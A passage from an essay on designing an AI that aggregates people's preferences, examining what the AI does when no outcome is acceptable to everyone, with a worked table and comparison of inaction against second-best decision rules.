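The warning applies to any change that rules out impossible demands but still requires meeting possible ones, however burdensome. It applies much less to a well-being floor, because an objector cannot demand control over others when only their own well-being counts. It also applies much less if only people's preferences about themselves count, provided the designer can tell which preferences those are.

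### When nothing is acceptable

None of these changes guarantees that a useful outcome will be acceptable, so the designer also has to decide what the AI does when the acceptable set is empty. Randall thought the important thing was for it to "fail gracefully" and not create an AI that tortures people. The obvious way to fail gracefully is for the AI to do nothing. The table shows each person's gain or loss compared with a world without AI, by their own ranking.

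| What the AI does | Bob | Dave | Each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −90 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps everyone, including Dave | −85 | +40 | +40 |
| Punishes Dave and helps everyone else | +40 | −1,000 | +40 |

Everyone, including Bob, would be better off if the AI helped than if it did nothing. If inaction also allowed somebody to launch an unaligned AI, that AI could kill all the people the floor was meant to protect.

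A second-best rule would let the AI choose among the unacceptable outcomes. If the rule were to minimize the number of people below the baseline, the options would tie, because each leaves one person there. If a thousand people shared Bob's view, the AI would punish Dave under that rule. If the rule were to minimize the largest loss, the AI would help everyone, because 85 is less than 90 or 1,000. But multiplying all of Bob's numbers by 20 would describe the same preferences, and the AI would then punish Dave. If the AI measured losses in well-being instead, Bob would lose nothing when it helped everyone, so it wouldn't punish Dave. The designer would still have to defend that measure to Bob.

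One advantage of inaction is that it discourages people from misrepresenting their preferences. A commenter on Kosoy's proposal pointed out that the AI lawyers would be more willing to lie if failure to agree were less terrible. Someone who expected to do well under a second-best rule might falsely reject every outcome to bring that rule into effect. If a veto led to inaction instead, they would lose the AI's benefits too. This advantage disappears if the AI knows what people really want.

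When preferences are known, a second-best rule based on well-being seems better than inaction, as long as it forbids torture and other severe harm to anyone. Under this rule, the AI would cure Tomas and leave Dave alone, but it would overrule Bob and Hanna. A designer unwilling to overrule them should try to find out whether the acceptable set is empty while a world without the AI is still possible, perhaps by asking people what they would accept.
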